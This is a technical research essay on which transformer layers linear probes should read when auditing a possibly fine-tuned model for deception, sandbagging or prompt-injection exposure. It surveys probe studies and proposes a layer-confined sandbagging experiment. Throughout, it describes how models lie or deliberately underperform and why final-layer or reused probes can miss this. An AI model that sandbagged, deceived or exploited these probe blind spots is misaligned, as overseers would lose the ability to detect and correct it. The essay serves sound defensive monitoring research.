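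Finally, the auditor plots the held-out AUROC against depth, with confidence intervals. Reporting the score of the highest point overstates the probe's accuracy. Suppose all 80 layers of a model have the same true AUROC and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 80 values would be about 0.024 too high on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is smaller. The auditor should still choose the layer on one set of held-out data and report its score on another.

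### Layer numbers and the last stored state

Studies number layers differently. Goyal and colleagues count the embeddings as index 0, so their index 48 is h(48), the state after 48 blocks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) numbers the blocks from zero. Its formula places 60% depth in an 80-block model at layer 47, whose output is also h(48). An off-by-one error can matter to an auditor who suspects a late change, because it can determine whether the probe reads the state before or after the first changed block.

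Percentages can also mislead near the end of the model. The layer that Goyal and colleagues describe as closest to the output is at 97% depth, which is h(78) in their two 80-block models. A probe there cannot detect a change confined to the last two blocks.

For many models, the Hugging Face Transformers library returns L+1 states, and the last one is h(L) after the model's final normalisation. This step usually divides each state by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A sudden rise or fall in probe accuracy at the last point of a sweep may therefore come from the normalisation rather than from the last block. The auditor can avoid this by recording the last block's output directly.

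### How much the middle layers gain

*Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) found that intermediate layers of language models can outperform the final layer on a range of tasks. Odonnat and colleagues asked how much of such a gain comes from depth and how much from where the probe reads within a block. They probed the residual stream at the end of each block and seven other outputs inside the block, such as the attention output and the inner activations of the MLP. They call these places modules.

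The study tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, including sorting news by topic and judging sentiment. Each probe's input was the layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the text. Probes on the final layer's residual stream had an average accuracy of 55.5% to 61.5%, depending on the model. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with averages calculated from the nine models' results.

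| Where the probe reads | Smallest change | Average | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% depth | −1.1 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Second normalisation at 60% depth | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| Best layer and module for each model | +2.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 |

Moving the probe from the final layer to 60% depth raised accuracy by only half a point on average and lowered it for one model. Reading the second normalisation at the same depth added about two more points, so most of the improvement came from the choice of module. The last row is an upper limit because Odonnat and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the best location for each model. The best depth for the second normalisation was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families.

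The second normalisation rescales the residual stream between a block's attention and its MLP. It adds no information about the text, so the gain must come from the form of the vector. Rescaling may help because it gives all token vectors a similar length before the probe averages them. Without it, a few very long vectors can dominate the average. An auditor can test this explanation by rescaling each token's raw state before averaging.

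These figures suggest that an auditor loses little accuracy by probing the residual stream at the final layer. The largest gain from depth alone was 1.3 points on a baseline of 59.9, or about 2% in relative terms. A mid-depth probe would need a relative gain of 11% to offset a 10% probability of a late change, and a 2% gain would not offset even a 5% probability. Accuracy on topic and sentiment tasks is, however, only a rough guide to how well a probe detects deception.

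### Saturated scores and readable prompts

Deception probes can score almost perfectly at nearly every layer, in which case comparing layers does little to identify the best one. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to be honest and once with a system prompt to give a deliberately false answer. The probes used the model's state at the last token of the answer. In all four models, AUROC stayed above 0.996 from 30% depth to the final layer.

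It was also above 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers, which is suspiciously early for a probe meant to detect lying. The honest and deceptive examples have different system prompts, and a probe can detect this difference at almost any layer. For this reason, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, but a probe can still detect the difference in later layers.

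Kumar used a flaw in the data to test this explanation. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. If the probe detected lies, it should have scored these examples lower. However, its AUROC in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.998 for examples where the model lied and 0.999 for those where it answered correctly, and in the largest model it was 1.000 and 0.998. The probe was therefore detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to comply, but not whether the answer was false.

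Such a flat profile also makes the location of the peak almost arbitrary. In Kumar's study, the best layers were at 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% depth, in order of model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, resampling the data gave a 95% interval for the peak of 3% to 94% depth. These results can't confirm or refute an earlier finding by Boxo and colleagues (2025) that probe accuracy for deception in Qwen models peaks at about two-thirds depth.

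Probes at different layers can score almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on and still differ greatly on other data. Kumar trained probes only on unstyled answers and tested them on answers in eight styles, such as pirate talk and academic prose. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe at layer 27 averaged an AUROC of 0.485 across the styles, which is no better than chance. In a second experiment, a probe at layer 34 of the same model averaged 0.918 on the same styles. Both probes were almost perfect on unstyled answers. Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer, but the average for the 4-billion-parameter model also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to 0.910, so other differences may have contributed.

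Broader training data also helped in the second experiment. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training set, the probe at layer 34 averaged 0.983 on the other four.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A probe for malicious instructions shown on the screen scored 0.998, but follow-up controls indicated that it could have relied on the amount and template of the overlaid text. The scores were 0.705 and 0.771 for two other ways of delivering the instructions. The test set had only 20 trajectories (complete runs of the agent).

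The best-known deception probes also score too high to be of much use for comparing layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025, and Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 for them. No other layer could score noticeably higher on the same data, even if it were better on harder data.

### Token position and the place of the peak

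Probes for prompt injection reach their peak accuracy at layers spread across much of the network. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at each layer of eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They labeled an example positive if the latest material the agent had retrieved contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

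The strictest test used only tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from the training data. At the best layer of each model, AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and it came later in the other four models. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the best layer ranged from 6% to 29% of the way through the model.

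Part of this spread may be chance, because Dong and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the strict test, and neighbouring layers usually gave a strong signal too. The peak can also move easily in another model, Qwen3-8B. The layer used was 25 when the training data was all in English or all in Chinese, and 34 when it combined the two. Accuracy on the English test was almost the same despite this nine-layer shift, at 0.975 for the English-only probe and 0.972 for the combined one.

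The early peaks make sense because an injected instruction, like a password, is part of the input. Detecting a lie in the model's own answer may require information that appears only after the model has computed the true answer and selected a different one. A layer that works well for detecting injections may therefore be too early for detecting lies.

The studies also differ in token position. Dong and colleagues read the state just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Kumar read the state at the last token of the finished answer, while Goyal and colleagues averaged states over the whole answer. Probes applied to the answer's tokens can also use information from its text.

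Dong and colleagues compared probes at different positions in two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The signal was strongest and most consistent close to the marker. It could persist after the model's written reasoning, but it weakened once the model had written a tool command. Those later probes still fitted their training data well, so the problem would not have been visible in their training scores. The best layer at one position may not be the best at another, so an auditor who changes the position should repeat the layer sweep.

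### What the layer nearest the output adds

Goyal and colleagues asked how much access to a model an auditor needs to detect lies. They used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. In the part they used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. If it ignored the instruction to deceive and answered correctly, the reply counts as honest.

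The experiment covered four models, with about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts per model. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on 100 to 3,000 of these transcripts. At the lowest level of access, a probe received compressed word counts from the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. The next level added eight numbers summarising how probable and how certain the model's tokens were. Further levels added the residual stream at 97%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 20% depth, averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers by a fixed random projection.

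At each level of access, Goyal and colleagues kept the small networks they had already trained on the earlier inputs, trained a new one on the added layer, and combined all their outputs in a weighted sum. They repeated every combination of access, data and probe size 64 times with different random choices. The table gives the mean AUROC with 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe size.

| Model | Reply text | + token probabilities | + 97% depth | + 95%, 90% and 80% | + 60% | + 20% |
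|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the layer at 97% depth added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the largest probe, the gain from the layer at 97% depth fell from about 0.20 with 100 transcripts to 0.08 with 3,000. On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a higher AUROC (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts with none (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average AUROC across models by at most 0.035.

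Mistral was the exception. With 3,000 transcripts, adding its token probabilities helped slightly more than adding the layer at 97% depth. Using 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers also worked better than using 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding the layer at 60% depth further raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.975 to 0.989, cutting the gap to a perfect score by more than half. The same step roughly halved the gap for Gemma.

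The compression explains much of Mistral's later gain. As a check, Goyal and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions separately to the compressed and full states. For Mistral with access down to 97% depth, the compressed version reached 0.971 and the full version 0.994. Adding the other five layers raised the full version only to 0.997. An auditor who keeps the full state can therefore expect even less from extra layers, at least on this kind of lie.

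This experiment shows that most of the signal for a familiar type of lie is still readable at 97% depth, but not that a late layer is better than a middle one. Goyal and colleagues always added layers starting near the output, so no probe read the layer at 60% depth without the four above it. If every layer on its own would reach an AUROC of 0.98, the first one added would appear to produce the whole gain and the others none. To compare the layer at 97% depth with a middle one, an auditor would have to train a separate probe on each.

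### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

The scores fell when Goyal and colleagues applied the same probes to other types of lie. With 3,000 transcripts and all layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type used in training and 0.67 on the new ones. In one new type, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In another, the model gives a wrong answer to a similar multiple-choice question. In the third, it describes its character as the opposite of what it normally claims.

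More access to the model helped detect some of these lies but not others. For false denials, using all layers instead of the reply text raised AUROC from 0.405 to 0.678 on Mistral and from 0.628 to 0.870 on Qwen. Part of Qwen's score came from separating replies that denied knowledge from those that admitted it. When every reply in the test was a denial, Qwen's probe scored only 0.624.

For wrong multiple-choice answers, using hidden layers made the results worse on two of three models. Llama's probe scored 0.570 with token probabilities and 0.492 with all layers, and Mistral's score fell from 0.558 to 0.471. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a few summary numbers carry over better because they are less specific to one type of lie. The reply format may also matter, since these replies were a single letter and the training replies were one or two sentences.

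More training data didn't solve the problem either. When the probes used all layers, their average score on new types of lies fell from 0.701 with 300 transcripts to 0.668 with 3,000, although scores on the familiar type kept rising. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. On Llama, the probes transferred best to lies about the model's own character, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. This fits Kumar's results for correct answers given under an instruction to lie.

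Differences in the best layer do not seem to explain why probes transfer badly between types of deception. Kumar retrained each probe in the two larger Gemma models at the layer that was best for the new type, and the average AUROC fell by 0.05 in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.03 in the largest one. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the starting averages in this test are higher than those in Kumar's main transfer results.

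In image models, unfamiliar data shifted the best depth for probing. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption got worse, the best layer moved earlier, and the gain from probing the best location instead of the final layer grew. When they fine-tuned an image model on the task, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. The best depth therefore depended on how close the task was to what the model had been trained to do. The evidence from language models is less consistent, since the later layer in Kumar's study performed better on unfamiliar styles than the earlier one.

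An auditor who wants to compare layers should test the probes on a type of deception that is absent from the probes' training data. On familiar types, the middle and late layers often differ by less than the measurement error, and layers that score the same there can perform very differently on unfamiliar types. Even then, the results describe only the model that the auditor tested. Nearly all the measurements here come from models as their developers released them, and fine-tuning a model to misbehave could change which layers a probe can read deception from.

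## Why a probe on the final layers can miss fine-tuned behaviour

A final-layer probe reads the model's state after every block that fine-tuning could have changed, so it cannot fail by reading too early. If a change to those blocks alters the model's answer, it must also alter the final state, because the unembedding computes the answer from that state. The final state therefore always reflects which answer the model is about to give, but not necessarily why. An auditor looking for sandbagging has to distinguish deliberate errors from unintentional ones, and the two may have nearly the same final state.

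Several mechanisms could cause a probe on the final layers to miss the reason for a model's answer. Each produces a different pattern in a layer sweep, and they need different fixes, such as probing an earlier layer, retraining the probe or using better training data.

### Late layers may discard what they no longer need

Suppose a model's middle layers compute that option C is correct, and a later block replaces C with B. The remaining blocks no longer need the information that C was correct, so they may overwrite it while preparing the next token. If they do, the AUROC of probes trained separately on each layer would rise until about the block that makes the switch, then fall in the last layers.

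Older language models show this kind of decline for grammatical information. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, probed BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, three 12-layer models with different training objectives. The five tasks included recognising names and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person. Instead of accuracy, the study reports compression:

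compression = N·log₂K / MDL

Here N is the number of examples and K the number of possible labels, so the numerator is the number of bits needed to send the labels without using the model's states. The minimum description length (MDL) is the number of bits needed when a probe predicts the labels from the states, and it increases with the effort needed to learn the probe. Random guessing gives a compression of 1, and higher values mean that the property is easier to read from the states.

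In all three models, compression rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the last one. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the fall to the training objectives. BERT and XLNet are trained to recover the original words at the end, which favours states with less information about context. ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another model has replaced, and it kept more of its linguistic information in the deeper layers. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, grammatical information usually became concentrated in earlier layers. They attribute this to the final layers losing grammatical information as they came to hold information specific to the new task.

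Information about the task a model was fine-tuned on can persist to the final layer. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve language tasks, then connected the output classifier to an earlier layer and discarded the layers above. For a RoBERTa model that judged Yelp reviews, discarding the top four layers lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5, without further training. The information needed for the task was thus nearly complete four layers before the end, and the last layers kept it in almost the same form. ELECTRA's performance, however, dropped quickly when the researchers removed even one or two layers.

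Researchers have therefore measured a loss of information in the last layers, but only in small models that predate current chat models, and for properties that fine-tuning did not target. In sandbagging, the model is trained to give a wrong answer, and it needs some knowledge only as an intermediate step in producing that answer. The results on grammar suggest that this knowledge could fade in the last layers, while those of Phang and colleagues suggest that whatever produces the wrong answer would not.

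### A rotated state defeats an old probe, not a new one

The last layers could also keep the information but move it to a different direction. Suppose that fine-tuning rotates every state at a layer, so that h′ = Rh for some rotation matrix R. A probe with the rotated weights w′ = Rw then gives the same score as before:

w′·h′ = (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

An auditor who trains a new probe on the rotated states can find these weights, so a pure rotation does not lower probe performance in an ordinary layer sweep. It does lower performance when the auditor reuses a probe from another model or layer without retraining it.

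The size of the harm is easy to estimate in a simple case. If the scores of the positive and negative examples follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With d = 2, AUROC is 0.92. If the states vary equally in all directions and the separating direction turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps only cos θ of the distance. A turn of 60 degrees halves d and lowers AUROC to 0.76, and a turn of 90 degrees reduces the old probe to chance.

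*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a method that can detect such drift. It trains truth probes on an unmodified model, at layers from 40% depth upwards, and keeps the probes with a training AUROC of at least 0.95. It then applies them, without retraining, to fine-tuned versions of the model. An auditor who has the original model can copy this procedure, but should plot the scores layer by layer, because the study's summary averages AUROC over all the layers it kept, which would dilute a loss confined to the last few.

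Fine-tuning can also make a newly trained probe perform worse. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) took three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and applied six preference-training methods, which train a model towards answers that people or a grading model prefer. They used a probe at each layer to tell the preferred answer in a pair from the rejected one. The signal was strongest in the early-middle or middle-late layers. KTO and GRPO made the signal easier to read, and PPO and SimPO left it about the same. DPO and ORPO made it harder to read in the Llama and Qwen models.

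To explain the losses, the researchers learned a shared set of features for the original and trained models and compared each feature's direction and strength in the two. They conclude that DPO mainly rotated features and ORPO weakened them. Since they retrained their probes, rotating the whole state could not have caused the loss under DPO. The features would have to rotate by different amounts, so that previously distinct directions overlap.

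The evidence from ORPO is harder to interpret because the training also damaged the models. The Llama model's average score on a general chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker preference signal may be one symptom of a broader failure. Sinha and colleagues also examined features around the layer where probes worked best, not at the final layer. Their results show that the training method affects how easily probes can read the preference signal, but they don't show that the loss is worst near the output. They cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which DPO made toxicity harder to read in early layers and moved it to later ones.

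### Training on answers shapes the final state most directly

The final state at a given position has only one use, which is to predict the next token. Training on example answers therefore acts on the final state in a very specific way. Let g be the final state after the last normalisation, U the unembedding matrix and y the next token in the example. The loss at that position is

−log p_y, where p = softmax(Ug)

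and its gradient with respect to g is

Uᵀ(p − e_y)

where e_y is a vector with a 1 for token y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient depends only on the model's token probabilities and the token that the example requires. It does not depend on whether the model has a hidden reason for choosing that token.

In an extreme case, a probe on the final layer cannot distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest but less able one. Suppose the two models share an unembedding matrix U and final normalisation, and give the same next-token probabilities at some position. If g and g′ are their normalised final activations there, the token scores Ug and Ug′ can differ only by a constant added to every score. U ordinarily has far more rows than columns, which normally forces g and g′ to be equal. Any probe on g, linear or not, then gives both models the same score at that position. Their middle layers may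 still differ, because different computations can lead to the same probabilities.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not go that far, since each example specifies one token rather than a whole distribution. Two models may both give option B a probability of 98%, while the sandbagging model puts most of the remaining 2% on the correct option, C, and the honest model spreads it evenly over the other options. A probe on the final layers can use such differences. Token probabilities helped Goyal and colleagues' probes, so the lies in that experiment did leave traces in the output distribution.

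If this mechanism is right, the probe's score should fall in the last layers when deliberate errors are compared with honest errors that have the same wording. The score may not fall when deliberate errors are compared only with correct answers, because the two can differ in confidence or other features of the output. A high final-layer score in that second test is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects intent.

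The algebra is exact, but only experiments can show how closely real models approach the extreme case. Phang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They fine-tuned ALBERT twice on the same task with different random seeds and compared the states using CKA. The later layers of the two versions resembled each other, but not any layer of the original model. Training for the same answers led to similar late states, though both versions also started from the same weights. The study did not include a direct test, which would compare a model that gives wrong answers on purpose with one that gives them by mistake.

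### Prompted lies may point in a different direction

An auditor without labelled examples of sandbagging usually has to train the probe on a substitute, such as lies the model tells on instruction. The probe then learns whatever direction best separates these lies from honest answers. A model fine-tuned to sandbag may not use that direction, particularly if the probe learned to recognise the instruction or role-play.

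Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured the effect of such a mismatch in an unmodified Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, where its AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so the information needed to detect sandbagging was present at the layer they used, the 15th of 32.

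Yoo and Skapars then tested whether the role-play data could have produced a better probe. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the role-play states varied most, then selected about 14 of them with a search that used some sandbagging labels. A probe trained on the role-play data using only these directions reached 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data thus contained most of the information needed for the probe, but unrestricted training gave more weight to other directions. The directions with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full state.

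Selecting good directions was harder without labelled examples of sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well the direction would probably generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.662, closing only a quarter of the gap to 0.832. The same procedure closed 78% of the gap in a test on reports about insider trading, so it can work better when the new kind of deception is closer to the training data.

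If this mismatch is the cause, a layer sweep would find that the proxy-trained probe scores low at every layer where the two kinds of deception use different directions, while a probe trained on the behaviour itself does well at the same layers. Moving the proxy-trained probe to an earlier layer would then help little. An auditor who tries only the final layer could easily blame the choice of layer for a failure caused by the training data. Yoo and Skapars tested a single layer and no fine-tuned models, so their experiment cannot show whether the mismatch grows near the output or whether fine-tuning makes it worse.

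### Style and format can shift or blur the scores

Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, for example by making its answers shorter or putting them in a fixed format. These changes could affect the late layers most, because those layers prepare the wording. A change can disturb a probe in two ways, depending on whether the change is the same for every answer.

If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every state, each score changes by w·δ. Suppose honest answers scored −2 on average before fine-tuning and deceptive ones +2, with an alarm threshold at 0. A shift of +3 moves the averages to +1 and +5. The order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but the average honest answer now sets off the alarm. A shift of −3 would instead move the average deceptive answer below the threshold. Neither a sweep that reports only AUROC nor the drift test described above can detect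 this problem, so the auditor also has to look at the scores of ordinary, honest answers from the suspect model.

If the style varies from answer to answer, it adds noise. Take again two groups whose means are 2 standard deviations apart, with an AUROC of 0.92. Suppose variation in format adds independent noise along the probe's direction, with twice the original standard deviation. The total standard deviation is then √5, or about 2.2 times the original, and AUROC falls to 0.74. A probe could learn to ignore this noise by using another direction if its training examples varied in the same way, but uniform examples contain no such variation to learn from.

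Zhao and colleagues measured a large shift in the average state in the late layers, which supports part of this account, but they did not test how this shift affects a deception probe. In Kumar's tests on unfamiliar styles, the later of two layers did better. Style can therefore make a probe fail, but the evidence that its effect is greatest near the output is mixed.

### What layer sweeps on fine-tuned models found

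*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that probes get worse in the final layers of a fine-tuned model. The researchers applied LoRA to all linear layers to fine-tune copies of Llama 3.1 70B on harmless tasks or on ciphers that let users hide harmful requests. They then compared how well a linear probe detected harmful requests from the last token's activations across the model's 80 layers.

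Probes on most of the middle layers generalised well, and performance degraded only at the very start and end of the model. Layer 32, at 40% depth, scored slightly higher than any other, but nearby layers scored similarly. An auditor of a comparable model would therefore gain little by searching for the single best layer, and would mainly need to avoid the two ends.

The probe's training data included harmful requests in several ciphers and came from the fine-tuned models themselves, so a mismatch between prompted and trained behaviour probably does not explain the late decline. The last layers may instead have discarded the information once the response was determined. Another possible explanation is that the researchers trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned models together. If those models differed most near the output, a shared probe would have been least accurate there.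 An auditor who trains a probe for a single model would not have this problem.

The ablation is also limited as evidence about sandbagging, because its labels mark whether a request is harmful. That is a property of the prompt, although the model has to understand the cipher to recognise it. As with prompt injections, a layer that works well for this task may be too early for detecting a deliberately wrong answer.

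In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied how 213 publicly available adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B changed the models' own behaviour. Most of the adapters were not built to change the model's safety. The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and a grading model scored compliance from 1 to 5. For each category, they compared the average scores to determine whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither.

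The probes had to predict this result without access to the model's responses to the harmful prompts. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model a question, such as how its safety behaviour had changed for malware, and the probes used the model's state at the last token of the question. One version trained a separate logistic regression on each layer. Another joined the states of all layers, compressed them to 512 numbers and passed them to a small neural network. The researchers used whichever version did best on validation data.

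The table gives the macro-F1 score in percent. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each of the three possible outcomes, then averages the three scores, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

| Test data | Qwen3-14B: probe | Random guessing | Gemma 3 12B: probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 61.4 | 29.5 | 37.9 | 31.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 62.6 | 32.9 | 58.0 | 32.8 |
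| New models, new categories | 39.4 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 31.3 |

The probes did well on new categories when they had been trained on the same model, but on new models their performance depended heavily on the model family. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned regularities specific to the training models. For an auditor with a single suspect model, either the bottom row or the top row applies, depending on whether the suspected behaviour resembles the training examples. The test sets were small, with 12 new models for Qwen and 9 for Gemma.

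In Qwen3-14B, the three tests had their strongest signal at different depths. The best layer for familiar models may therefore not be the best for an unfamiliar one, even with the same question and token position. This is a reason not to rely on any single layer, late or early. The scores in the table can't be used to measure how much combining layers improves on the best single layer, because the researchers had already chosen between the two versions.

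### Evidence in favour of late layers

The deception probes of Goyal and colleagues and of Kumar still worked well on late layers, close to the output, although nobody had fine-tuned the models they tested to deceive. Next-token prediction therefore does not necessarily erase the signs of a lie or of an instruction to lie.

Yoshida and colleagues found a clear role for late layers in fine-tuned models. They had trained additional adapters that let a model describe its own safety changes. They then took pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier, and made both begin their answer with "I became slightly". They copied activations from one model into the other and measured how much the probabilities of "safer" and "riskier" changed. The largest effects came from late MLPs at the word "slightly", just before the model's next word.

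Here the model was about to output the information as its next word, which is what late layers compute. The RoBERTa results fit this pattern too, because the fine-tuned model used its last layers to output the property that the classifier read. A final-layer probe is thus most likely to succeed when the behaviour directly determines the next token and the honest alternative would be a different token. There is less reason to expect a final-layer probe to detect the motive behind an answer.

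### Changes confined to one layer

Models with a change at a single known layer make useful test cases, because a researcher can follow the effect from its source to the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a similar test that changed activations instead of weights. The researchers added a probe's direction to the states at one layer and used probes at several depths to track the effect. The effect was clear at the targeted layer but disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the disappearance to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance.

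A late probe would have missed the single-layer intervention, but that intervention did not change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning that changes the answers must leave some effect in the final state. The experiment suggests that this effect may not stay in the direction where it began, so a researcher should train new probes after the changed layer instead of following one direction through the later layers.

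The effect a late change can have also depends on how much computation follows it. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested LoRA at single layers of Ouro, a family of models that pass the text through the same stack of layers several times before answering. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers applied the LoRA only during the last of four passes. A LoRA at layer 6 raised the model's score from 2.5 to 21.6 lines of the task. The score was only 2.6 with the LoRA at layer 20, although the model had learned the required answer format.

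In this model, a change close to the output could alter the form of an answer without adding the skill needed to work it out. Sandbagging may not need a new skill, because a model that has already computed the right answer only has to replace it. An auditor therefore cannot use this result to rule out a modification near the output. The result does make it less likely that such a modification could implement a behaviour that itself takes many steps, unless the model writes out its reasoning and so passes it through the lower layers again.

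### An experiment that could separate the causes

A more decisive test would confine fine-tuning to one band of layers at a time and then probe every layer. Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA in one segment of a model at a time but measured task accuracy rather than probe scores, as did the experiments on Ouro. *Stories in Space* tracked probe scores through the layers but did not change the weights.

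A researcher could take an open model with 48 blocks and train separate versions to sandbag on chemistry questions, changing only blocks 0 to 11, 12 to 23, 24 to 35 or 36 to 47, or all blocks. Each version should lose the same amount of accuracy, so that differences between the probes do not just reflect how strongly the model sandbags. Training with several random seeds per band would show how much the results vary by chance. Below the changed band, the states at the last token of the prompt should equal those of the original model, so comparing them would check the layer numbering.

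Each sandbagging model would also need a control that gives the same wrong answers by mistake. The researcher could make one by training a second copy, in the same band of layers and with the same answer format, to believe false claims about chemistry that lead to those answers. A probe might still separate the two models by some general trace of their training, so the test should include ordinary questions that both answer honestly. A probe that detects intent would give low scores to those honest answers in both models.

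The researcher would then compare three probes at every layer, testing each on questions absent from its training data. One would be trained on the sandbagging models' own answers, another on prompted lies, and the third on the original model and then kept fixed. If the probe trained on real sandbagging got worse only near the output, the problem would be in the late layers. The researcher could then repeat the test with correct answers in place of the counterpart's mistakes, to find out whether those layers had lost the information or only come to resemble an honest model's. If the probe trained on real sandbagging worked at every layer and the one trained on prompted lies failed, the problem would be the proxy data. If the fixed probe ranked the answers correctly but flagged too many of them, that would suggest a shifted baseline.

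The version with changes only in blocks 36 to 47 matters most to an auditor worried about a late modification. Testing it would show how often a final-layer probe detects sandbagging when only the last quarter of the model has changed, and how much of the signal a probe could already read a few layers earlier.

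## Choosing layers when the site stays unknown

Until someone runs such an experiment, an auditor without the original model has to choose layers by a general rule. The simplest rules use a single layer: a fixed middle depth, the layer with the best cross-validated score, or the final layer. An auditor can also pair a middle layer with the final one, join the states of all layers into one long vector, or average the scores of separate probes. Recent papers have used most of these rules, but nearly always on models that nobody had secretly modified, so we can learn from their results how readable each layer is but very little about coverage.

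### A fixed middle layer or the final one

An auditor can fix the depth at, say, 50% before looking at any scores. This takes no labelled data and avoids inflating the result by picking the layer that scores best. *Activation Oracles* (2025) offers some support for choosing a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the researchers trained theirs on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth. On classification tasks, it did about equally well at all three depths. On three tests that were unlike the training tasks and used models that keep a secret, it did worse at 75% than at 50%. An oracle is far more flexible than a linear probe, so the best depth for a probe may differ.

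Published choices vary too much to define a standard middle depth. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose layers 12, 19 and 20 of 32 for three behaviours in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22 of 80 for their deception probe, and McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 to detect high-stakes conversations. A probe at layer 22 covers little more than a quarter of the blocks. This didn't matter to its developers, who weren't looking for a hidden modification, but an auditor who used the same layer would have the same limited coverage.

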